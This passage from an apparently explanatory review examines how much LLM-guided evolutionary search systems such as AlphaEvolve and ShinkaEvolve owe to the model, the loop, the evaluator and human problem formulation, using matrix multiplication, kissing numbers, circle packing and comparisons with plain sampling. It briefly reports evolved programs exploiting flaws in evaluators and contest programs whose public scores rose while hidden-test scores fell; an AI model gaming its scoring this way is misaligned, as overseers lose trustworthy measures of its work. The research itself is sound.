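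Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting each from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

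Finding such a method amounts to writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, with one piece for each multiplication. AlphaEvolve evolved a program to find the pieces rather than proposing them itself. It started from an ordinary program that improves a guess through many small numerical adjustments. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of pieces it reached and how often it reached that number. To rule out numerical error, it rounded every entry to a whole or half number before checking.

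The evolved program accumulated 15 changes, including a better optimiser, random noise and a penalty for entries far from whole or half numbers. The researchers had asked for nearly whole-numbered solutions in the prompt, so the idea behind the penalty did not originate with the model, though a reader of the final code might think it did. The array was also an old representation that had guided work on the problem since Strassen.

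### How the records have held up

The claim of a first improvement in 56 years depends on what counts as the same problem. In a footnote, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Those methods do not correspond to sums of the kind AlphaEvolve searched for, and they do not work on larger matrices cut into 4×4 blocks. An earlier DeepMind system had also found a method that uses 47 multiplications but works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

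Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that the 48-multiplication method matters much. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he points out that one complex multiplication takes three real ones. For matrices of real numbers, the new method would therefore need between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of its 48 multiplications involve complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to very large matrices, it needs about n^2.792 multiplications, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. Theoretical methods reach n^2.37 but are impractical. These objections concern the value of the result, and the method is still correct and new in the narrower setting.

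The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In dimension 11, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound to 593, one more than Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University, had found. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, Ganzhinov also set records in dimensions 10 and 14, which AlphaEvolve did not beat. Together AI has since reported 604 in dimension 11. That figure comes from the company's own platform, on which AI agents share partial results, but anyone with the coordinates of the spheres can check it.

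A gain of one sphere looks small beside the later gain of eleven, and the proven upper limit is 868. Davis finds Ganzhinov's route more interesting because his bounds came from studying geometric symmetries, which is more likely to help with other problems. That route offers a new representation rather than only a solution, although a single extra sphere can still give mathematicians something to analyse.

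*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published figures on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison does not hold the budget equal, so it shows that other hybrids can match some of AlphaEvolve's results, but not which system searches better.

### Millions of samples and thousands

FunSearch used millions of samples from its model, while Novikov and colleagues say that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. Davis calls this "a remarkable and unexpected improvement" and wants to know how they achieved it. On the measure from the previous section, a thousandfold reduction in samples corresponds to about 10 bits, though the better language model may not account for all of them.

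But AlphaEvolve differs from FunSearch in several ways at once, with stronger models, longer prompts that include more feedback, and room to rewrite whole programs. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, whereas Novikov and colleagues' own ablations show that AlphaEvolve improves as its model improves. This is evidence that the model contributes to the fall, but it doesn't establish how much.

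The amount of search per sample has also changed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that two million samples would take 160 evaluators two days, or about 14 seconds of processor time per program. For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve gives each program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds. If each program uses one processor for that time, a thousandfold reduction in samples reduces total evaluation time only fourteenfold. Some AlphaEvolve evaluations take around 100 hours of computing, in which case the total may not fall at all.

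### Programs that search and programs that generalise

The running times are longer because the model now writes programs that search for solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a large graph without certain short cycles. A conventional program changes one edge at a time and keeps the changes that help. It can test a vast number of graphs in the time a language model takes to write one program. In what the researchers call search mode, AlphaEvolve therefore evolves programs that do this kind of searching.

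Each program starts from the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. It may examine millions of candidates in that time, and the evaluator scores it by the best one it finds. Programs that make broad jumps tend to do well early in the search, and those that make fine corrections tend to do well later. The final construction often comes from several specialised programs used in succession.

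Search mode therefore places one search inside another, and the inner search can be as blind as any in digital evolution. A count of calls to the model does not include this inner search. The model contributes a method of searching, which may show a good grasp of the problem or may be a standard numerical routine with well-chosen settings. The evolved programs are hard to interpret, and since each one only has to improve a particular construction, the score does not reward transfer to other problems. The resulting constructions can still be valuable. One of them, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, led Terence Tao, a co-author of the study, to write a separate paper.

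In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size n, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. The score therefore depends on how well the program transfers between sizes. Memorising the best answer for n = 11 doesn't help at n = 12, but a program can still fit the tested sizes and fail beyond them. A proof that it works for every size rules this out. For the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of points containing a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof in a form a computer could check.

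That chain comes closer to insight than anything in search mode, because it has both transfer and a correct explanation of why the solution works. But Deep Think supplied the explanation, so we can infer little from it about what AlphaEvolve's model understood when it wrote the program. Generalizer mode is harder, and most of the study's constructions came from search mode. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most of the study's 67 problems and improved on it for several. The researchers add that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

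Georgiev and colleagues also compared cheap and expensive models. On an inequality from analysis, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, a difference of about one bit. Its output cost a thirtieth as much, so many cheap runs were the better bargain, and the whole search cost a few dollars. On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in some calls to a weaker model sometimes worked better than using the strong one alone, perhaps because it added variety to the suggestions. The value of the prior thus depends on the problem, and on easy problems more attempts can replace it.

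They also varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20. With more threads, the search reached a record sooner but used more calls in total. The results were noisy, but they fit the idea that a call is more useful when it can build on earlier ones.

### What expert hints changed

FunSearch provides the clearest measurement of how much a human hint helps. It did not find a full-sized I(15,10) until the search was restricted to sets with a symmetry that the researchers had noticed, and then it found one in two of five runs. Novikov and colleagues also improved some of their matrix results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, although the 48-multiplication method came from a simple starting program.

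Accounts of how much human work AlphaEvolve needs differ widely. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes significant effort over many months to discover the constraints and rewards that guided the system to valid solutions. Both accounts may be right, since writing one evaluator is quick but learning which evaluator to write can take much longer. That learning changes the search space and the partial scores, and so raises p, but readers can't tell from the final result whether p rose because of this human work or because of a better model.

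### One model under two budgets

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports runs from September 2026, including the failures, in which models worked without human guidance. It tested five models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. The models could run code, test partial proofs and consult an offline library of papers. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

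A prerelease version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The harness underestimated Astra's prices, so the spending limit for its attempts was actually between $545 and $572. The researchers later counted only solutions that had cost at most $300.

They then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying software around the model. It solved three more conjectures, including one it had already disproved in the original run for $405.

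| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. The extra spending led to more solutions, but the average cost per solved conjecture rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000, partly because some of the money went to solving the same conjectures again.

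Astra's results suggest that it can solve certain conjectures reliably and most others hardly ever, rather than succeeding by luck over many attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and never succeeded. If every conjecture had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, the 14 successes in 192 attempts would put that chance at 7%, and six successes in a row on conjecture 74 would have a probability of one in seven million. The chance must therefore differ enormously between conjectures. Solving two conjectures when the other models solved none would be weak evidence that Astra is better, but it solved those two in all ten attempts.

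Search could still be part of the explanation, because a single attempt lasted many hours and Astra could try and abandon any number of ideas within it. Lean gave Astra error messages but no score for being close to a proof, so Astra had less help from its evaluator than FunSearch did. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it lacks a graded score.

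The solutions also do not look like retrieval of one stored answer. Bloom tentatively counts three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of conjecture 74 and three among the four proofs of conjecture 126. Conjecture 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Astra disproved it by constructing a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this a more natural way to see it. Mathematicians have not yet worked out how new the ideas in these proofs are, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method.

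### What an existence proof leaves out

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI contributions to research mathematics as an existence proof that such contributions are possible. Similarly, one verified construction from FunSearch or AlphaEvolve shows that the hybrid can reach a result beyond the published record. It also rules out the simplest form of memorisation, in which the complete answer was already in the training data. It doesn't show how much credit belongs to the model, the loop, the evaluator or the people who chose the search space, because all of them were involved.

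The number of failures is just as important for judging how much was due to repeated attempts. Davis complained in 2025 that the AlphaEvolve team had published statements of only the 13 problems on which the system improved the record, leaving out the more than 37 others. He asked for the failures, the settings tried, the computing used and the hours of human work. Georgiev and colleagues partly met this request by reporting the cases where AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known construction.

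Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, that "successes are announced and failures are not." The Erdős problems are now an example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures on its list by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The list records every known solution, whoever found it, but not outside attempts that failed.

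## Controlled comparisons: guided evolution against plain sampling

Measuring how much the model, the loop or the formulation of the problem contributes to a discovery requires changing one and keeping the others fixed. Such experiments are still uncommon, and most so far remove the loop by comparing evolutionary program search with independent sampling from the same model. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which included a comparison with random search on an equal budget.

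### Two simple methods and a budget of $20

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The second method asks the model for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and puts them and their scores into the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch. Neither method selects programs by score until the end, when it returns the best one.

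The three methods worked on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with $20 in model fees for each. All used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained as little expert knowledge as possible. The models' training data ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models could not have memorised those answers.

| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
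|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
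| Distance ratio of 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, dimension 11 | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both counts include two ties, the uncertainty inequality and the distance ratio, on which every method reached the same value. The kissing number result is hardly a success for any method, since the record before AlphaEvolve was already 592. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger.

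The pattern was similar outside mathematics. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling did so on only two. First drafts for these competitions almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let both simple methods repair their programs.

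The main weakness of the mathematical comparison is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because testing all three methods cost more than $70 each time. Its losses could therefore be due to bad luck. Poor configuration is a less likely explanation, since ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs and the researchers adjusted some settings in its favour.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three other evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks in *Evolution or Illusion?*, which gives an idea of how much luck matters. OpenEvolve is an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, EvoX revises its own rule for choosing which programs to show the model, and AdaEvolve adapts its search during a run. On the Heilbronn problem, the expected best score from 40 runs was 15% to 19% higher than the expected score from one, while the methods differed by less than 4% with one run each. AdaEvolve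 scored highest with one run, but EvoX did with 40. A single run of ShinkaEvolve is therefore enough to doubt that an elaborate loop has a large advantage on a $20 budget, but not enough to rank the methods.

### Hints and formulations

In the circle-packing task, ShinkaEvolve has to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Its standard prompt includes expert advice, such as using a numerical routine to set the radii once the centres are in place. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in three of three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

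With only six runs, the four successes would split this way between the prompts 20% of the time even if the prompt made no difference. In a second test, the expert prompt made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct their own system's usual mistakes. If so, a comparison that gives one system a prompt tuned to it is partly a test of the prompt.

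Changing the formulation of a problem had a clearer effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Beyond some distance from zero, f never goes negative, and the same holds for its transform at some other distance. The two distances cannot both be very small, and the problem is to find how small their product can be. Mathematicians had shown that it can be as small as 0.3523 by using functions of the form

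f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] × e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π)x

where each H is a standard polynomial (a Hermite polynomial) and the α's are weights to choose. AlphaEvolve kept this form, found better weights and reached 0.3521, as did all three methods in the $20 test. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the new form, all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget. The change gained more than ten times as much as searching for weights in the old form had.

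The choice of search method may still matter on other problems. The old form leaves only three numbers to choose, which a competent numerical routine can do, so a better search method could improve the result very little. Gideoni and colleagues also shrank the search space of three other problems, for instance by limiting the circles' radii to 0.1, and again found that the methods performed equally or nearly equally well. But smaller spaces are easier for every method. In the much larger space of the kissing problem, all three methods fell more than 150 spheres short of AlphaEvolve's result.

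Adding terms to a sum changes the representation less than colouring a chessboard does, because it extends the old description without replacing it. Still, none of the systems could have taken this step, because the evaluator fixed the form of the function and they could change only the programs it scored.

### What an evolutionary proposal costs

Comparisons usually give each method the same number of candidates. *EvoX* (2026), for example, sets the budget as a fixed number of evaluation steps. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), a second study by Oved, Pony and colleagues, the group behind *Evolution or Illusion?*, argues that this favours evolution. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run, while an independent sample needs only the task description.

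The researchers ran each of three guided evolution methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, for 600 runs in total. All three methods used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Two tasks were mathematical, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem. The other three came from computer systems: scheduling requests to a language model (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers between data centres (Cloudcast) and ordering database transactions. For comparison, the researchers drew 8,000 independent samples for each task.

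Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7, so evolution used almost six times as much compute to produce the same number of candidates. In the terms used earlier, six times as many draws correspond to 2.6 bits.

When both methods used the same number of tokens and programs that exploited flaws in the evaluators were excluded, evolution and sampling were within 5% of each other on 12 of the 15 combinations. Evolution was ahead on 11 of these, and sampling was very slightly ahead on the other, within the margin of error. On the remaining three combinations, all involving the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin used to justify evolutionary systems is often an accounting artefact.

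Their figures support a weaker claim. After they removed the exploits, most of the gaps were small whether they counted candidates or tokens. When each side had the same number of candidates, evolution was within 5% of sampling on 11 of the 15 combinations. Counting tokens instead raised that to 12 and reduced the average advantage from 9% to 7%.

A small difference in score can also correspond to a large difference in difficulty. On circle packing, evolution beat plain sampling by 1% to 4%, while AlphaEvolve's record had improved on the previous one by only 0.07%. The last doubling of the number of independent samples raised the circle-packing score by 0.00%, so sampling might need an enormous number of further attempts to close even a 1% gap. Evolution may therefore save a great many attempts on a task where its advantage in score looks negligible.

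The equal-token comparison also covered only about the first fifth of the recorded evolution, because the samples used far fewer tokens than the evolutionary runs. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, while sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks. The researchers therefore treat evolution's margins over sampling as lower bounds.

Results with other models were mixed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution beat plain sampling by 1% to 7% on circle packing and by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Oved and colleagues tested on the three systems tasks, evolution won by 30% on average and by more than 50% on Cloudcast, where it had shown almost no advantage with GPT-5 mini. Evolution may have helped Gemini more because its first drafts were weaker and left more to repair, but Oved and colleagues leave open how much the loop helps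 in general.

The sixfold cost is not universal either. In Gideoni and colleagues' test, each program cost slightly less to generate with ShinkaEvolve than with the simple methods, partly because ShinkaEvolve sent some requests to cheaper models. The test accounted for cost by giving each method the same budget in dollars, and the simple methods still did well.

### Why the Heilbronn problem rewards editing

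The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle of area 1 so as to maximize the score, which is the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three of the points. The points form 165 triangles, and moving one point changes the areas of 45 of them, so enlarging the smallest triangle often makes another one too small. Many poor arrangements therefore cannot be improved by small movements.

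In circle packing, once the centres are fixed, a standard method called linear programming finds the best radii exactly, so a model that knows the method can write a respectable program at the first attempt. A first attempt at the Heilbronn problem is more likely to get stuck. An edit can then add more starting arrangements, or make the program handle several nearly smallest triangles together, and the next edit can build on that. Independent sampling has to produce all these improvements in a single draft. Oved and colleagues describe this as a long path of improvement, on which editing a good program keeps making it better.

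Getting a working program is also harder on the Heilbronn problem. When Haiku wrote programs from scratch, 5,988 of 8,000 attempts at circle packing gave valid results, but only 1,612 did on the Heilbronn problem. A loop that edits a valid program already has one that works. This alone can't explain the gap, since sampling's lower price makes up for about a fivefold loss of samples.

At equal cost on the Heilbronn problem, OpenEvolve beat sampling by 27% and AdaEvolve beat it by 23%, with overlapping margins of error. *AdaEvolve* (2026) gives a reason to expect AdaEvolve to do better than OpenEvolve, since it also describes the problem as deceptive, with many poor local optima, and reports that methods with fixed search rules often stop improving early. The similar scores suggest that building on earlier programs matters much more here than the rule for choosing them. Gideoni and colleagues'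 results fit this, because sequential sampling, which chooses earlier programs at random, scored 9% higher than independent sampling on the same problem.

### Keeping only the best program

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reduced the loop to one rule, with no archive. The model generates 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, and the best of the new programs replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. They compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model edits the original program every time, on three problems, each with a different open model of 20 to 32 billion parameters.

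Hill sampling did best on circle packing. Its best run took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or 7,168 programs, and beat the best published packing by less than 10⁻⁸. Hill sampling also did best on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. Adding an archive of top programs, measures to increase variety, or the output of earlier programs gave no significant benefit there. The methods did about equally well on sums and differences of sets.

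Beck and colleagues agree with Gideoni and colleagues that most of the machinery is unnecessary, but they find that editing the best program works better than starting from scratch. They matched the methods by number of programs, not tokens, so the objection from Oved and colleagues applies to their comparison, though probably less strongly because both prompts contain only one program.

The effect of hints also varied by problem. Removing the expert prompt and starting program made no difference to hill sampling on circle packing but worsened its results on the minimum overlap problem. On sums and differences of sets, the starting program seems to have misled the model. The program looked for sets of whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and may contain numbers in the millions. Hill sampling's best score on this problem was 1.1095, the same as ShinkaEvolve's in the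 $20 test. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues told the model that the best known set was sparse and reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score instead of about 96%. They had also changed the model, removed the starting program and allowed more running time, so the hint may explain only part of the improvement.

Plain sampling did much worse in an older study. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, drew up to 100,000 independent samples from GPT-3.5 on four problems, one of them the admissible set I(15,10) from FunSearch's ablations. The results remained well short of the best known solutions. A simple loop, essentially hill sampling with a batch of one, showed the model its best program so far and asked for one new version. It did better on average with only 500 requests.

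This result may differ from Gideoni and colleagues' because Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable than GPT-3.5. The tasks also differ. Zhang and colleagues asked for short rules, such as one that assigns a priority to each item, whereas Gideoni and colleagues let a program run its own numerical search for up to five minutes. A mediocre rule can't improve through such a search as it runs. Neither study separates the effect of the model from that of the task.

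In both the old and new studies, more complex methods did not reliably perform better. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was consistently best, and their simple loop was competitive with FunSearch and two other systems on three of the four problems.

### Where the credit goes

These comparisons reduce the credit due to elaborate loops, but brute force does not deserve that credit either, because a trained model's samples are guided by what it has learned. Independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve on some problems with several hundred programs, which suggests that each draw succeeded with a probability of very roughly one in several hundred. On that estimate, sampling supplied about nine bits of the information needed to find a solution. The rest came from what both methods shared, chiefly the model's learned prior and the problem formulation that people had chosen.

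The learned prior affects edits as well as first drafts. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model's edits make programs more like those common in its training data. This could make search more efficient on familiar problems and restrict it on unusual ones, as the starting program did with the sparse sets.

A more capable model does not necessarily provide a better prior for search. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models with independent sampling. The eight modern ones came within 4.2% to 4.6% of the best known solutions on average, with no advantage for GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. The ninth, an older model with 0.3 billion parameters, was 9.15% away. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) likewise finds that a model's basic ability is distinct from its usefulness inside a search loop.

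A defender of the deflationary reading can point out that independent sampling is still search, and that without feedback it depends entirely on the number of draws. A tie between sampling and evolution is therefore no evidence of insight. The programs themselves also search, under both methods. Beck and colleagues found that performance could improve markedly when each program had 20 seconds to run instead of five. That gain came from more computation inside the programs, with no change to the model or the loop.

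### Comparisons without a language model

An experiment that measures brute force directly has to remove the language model and keep the rest of the search. FunSearch's ablation did this by replacing the model with random mutation. Few later studies include such a test.

*EvoMO-SR* (2026) does so for symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data. Its search loop asks a language model to refine a formula while keeping its useful terms. The researchers replaced this step with a standard random mutation, which swaps one part of the formula for a randomly generated one. The language model's formulas were more accurate, both on data like those used in the search and on data outside that range. The test covered two datasets with five runs each, so it is a small confirmation of FunSearch's result in another field.

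The design of such a test must also specify what the random mutations act on. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026), language models evolved programs that generate codes for protecting quantum computers from errors. In about 1,650 rounds, the programs produced some 200,000 candidates, which yielded 465 distinct codes.

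One edit to a program that constructs codes can introduce an algebraic pattern that works for codes of many sizes, while a random change to a single code affects only that code. If random mutation of single codes did worse, the cause could be either the lack of a language model's prior or the less helpful representation. FunSearch's ablation avoided this problem because its random mutations altered the same kind of program that the language model wrote.

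Conventional optimisation software is another possible competitor. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) examines whether general-purpose solvers can match or surpass the algorithms that language models discover, and reports improved solutions to packing problems. These solvers contain no language model, but people have built decades of mathematics into them and write the equations that describe each problem. If the solvers matched or surpassed those algorithms, that would show that the result didn't require a language model, but not that brute force was enough.

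A fair budget is harder to define in these tests than in comparisons between two methods that use the same model. A random mutation takes almost no compute, while a language model has to generate thousands of tokens for each proposal. Giving both methods the same number of candidates therefore favours the language model, while giving them the same compute favours random mutation unless evaluating each candidate also takes a lot of compute. FunSearch's ablation is the most convincing of these tests because random mutation fell short even with about 25 times as many programs as the language model needed.

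## Records of search runs: what changes from one program to the next

Two search runs can reach the same score in different ways. In one, the model may have replaced a poor algorithm with a better one, while in the other it may have kept the original algorithm and adjusted a few numbers until it worked well. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the whole run that includes every program, its score, the earlier program the model edited to make it (its parent) and the prompt.

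### Ten records and their log

In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) reports breaking ten circle-packing records for $28 in model fees. The records come from Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998 and that accepted all ten results. The score is again the sum of the radii, but with 101 to 114 circles instead of 26. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 received the best program so far, its scores and up to 12 earlier ideas, and wrote a complete replacement.

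According to Sander's log, the starting program had beaten all ten records before the model changed anything. The old records were weak. Those for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were lower than the one for 101, even though adding a tiny circle in a gap in a packing of 101 gives a slightly larger sum. Together, the new packings beat the old records by 2.59. The model's edits contributed at most about 0.59 of that, and the starting program contributed the rest.

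The largest single improvement in the log, 0.24, came when the model began the search from hexagonal lattices as well as random arrangements. Sander counts this among the run's algorithmic innovations rather than as tuning, which is fair because the edit changed where the search starts. But hexagonal packing has long been known to be the densest way to pack equal circles in the plane, and that fact probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Sander believes the model worked out such ideas from the problem description and the scores alone, but a log of edits cannot establish that.

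Asvin G.'s account of insight raises two further questions: whether a new concept appears in response to failure, and whether later steps rely on it. In Sander's run, the lattice does not look like a response to failure, because it followed two successful edits and one reply that contained no code. Later programs did rely on it. One added a collection of stretched lattices, and another added moves that shift circles along the lattice. These additions barely affected the score, since the last nine rounds raised the total by only 0.02 and used $22.76 of the budget.

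### What 10,000 edits consisted of

Because one run cannot show what is typical, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs. The runs come from four systems: OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, which has the model write down lessons from earlier attempts. They used five language models on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

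The best programs descended from the starting program through only a few edits, with a median of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Most proposals were therefore not among the final program's ancestors, although some may have helped by appearing as examples in later prompts. These chains of edits are far shorter than the one David Silver describes in self-play, where millions of tiny discoveries build on one another.

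Pelleriti and colleagues read samples of edits and sorted them into nine types. Hyperparameter tuning changes only numbers or settings, such as step size. An architectural change replaces a central part of the algorithm, for instance by using two concentric heptagons instead of a 14-sided polygon. The other types are adding a component, refining an existing routine, making code faster, fixing a bug, removing code, tidying code, and adding or removing an outside library.

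A language model then labelled every edit. Pelleriti checked it by labelling 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed on the exact set of labels for 74.5% of them, which is respectable when one edit can have several labels. Agreement was worst on outside libraries. But the 200 edits came from only three runs, and Pelleriti had proposed the original categories himself, so an outsider might agree with the model less often.

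Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of raising it (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) were 3.58 times as high for edits involving outside libraries as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for faster code and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. If other edits raised the score 20% of the time, these ratios would correspond to success rates of 47%, 29% and 28%. Architectural changes were fairly rare, with 1,075 cases, and library changes were rarer still, with 104.

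Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most score gains come from a few rare types of edit, but their odds ratios do not show this, because they measure how often a score rises and not by how much. On some contest problems, a higher public score came with a lower score on hidden tests. Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general, and 1.27 times as common among the ancestors of the final program. The researchers do not list architectural changes among the over-represented types in either group.

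The labels also overlap. About two thirds of the edits had at least two labels, so a new algorithm and new constants were often part of the same edit. In one run on the first autocorrelation inequality, an edit imported two numerical libraries, JAX and Optax, and built a new optimiser around them. The score rose by 0.991, but the labels don't show how much of that gain came from the libraries, the optimiser or its settings.

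How much tuning a record contains depends partly on whether the model replies with edits or whole programs. On one contest problem, lines that repeated an earlier line with different numbers made up 20% of the changed code when a DeepSeek model replied with edits, and 2% when it wrote out whole programs. Whole rewrites probably change more lines, which lowers the percentage, but a preference for tuning may still be partly due to software that asks for small edits.

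### Deleted code that comes back

In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. In one Heilbronn run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old line returned within five rounds, then disappeared and returned again later. The median gap between deletion and return was five rounds, and the share of repeated lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

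The model may have returned to 0.99992 more because of what the prompts left out than because of what it failed to understand. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model which lines its predecessors had deleted, which implies that the prompts did not normally include this, and a model cannot learn from a failed attempt that the software never shows it. Taken alone, the repetition looks more like trial and error than insight, since someone who knew why 0.99992 was a poor choice would have little reason to return to it.

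The repeats also have more ordinary explanations. Putting back a line after trying an alternative is often sensible. Every deletion also adds to the lines that can later count as repeats, so we should expect some growth over a run. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the repeated lines as identical, but they write in an appendix that the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing.

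The model's own tendencies may also contribute. In *Mutation Without Variation*, language models made chains of 300 changes to small programs that steered an agent around a grid. The researchers accepted every valid change, whatever its effect. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared, when structures were compared without details such as whether the agent turned left or right. Random mutation in the same programming language showed no comparable narrowing, so the small language cannot be the whole explanation. Selection cannot explain the narrowing either, because no score guided the choice of programs.

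### Replaying a breakthrough

If a breakthrough depended on luck, the same prompt should rarely produce it again. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and sent each one to a model ten more times. The programs it returned almost always ran, but hardly any matched the original program exactly. Their median score was 0.76 times the original's.

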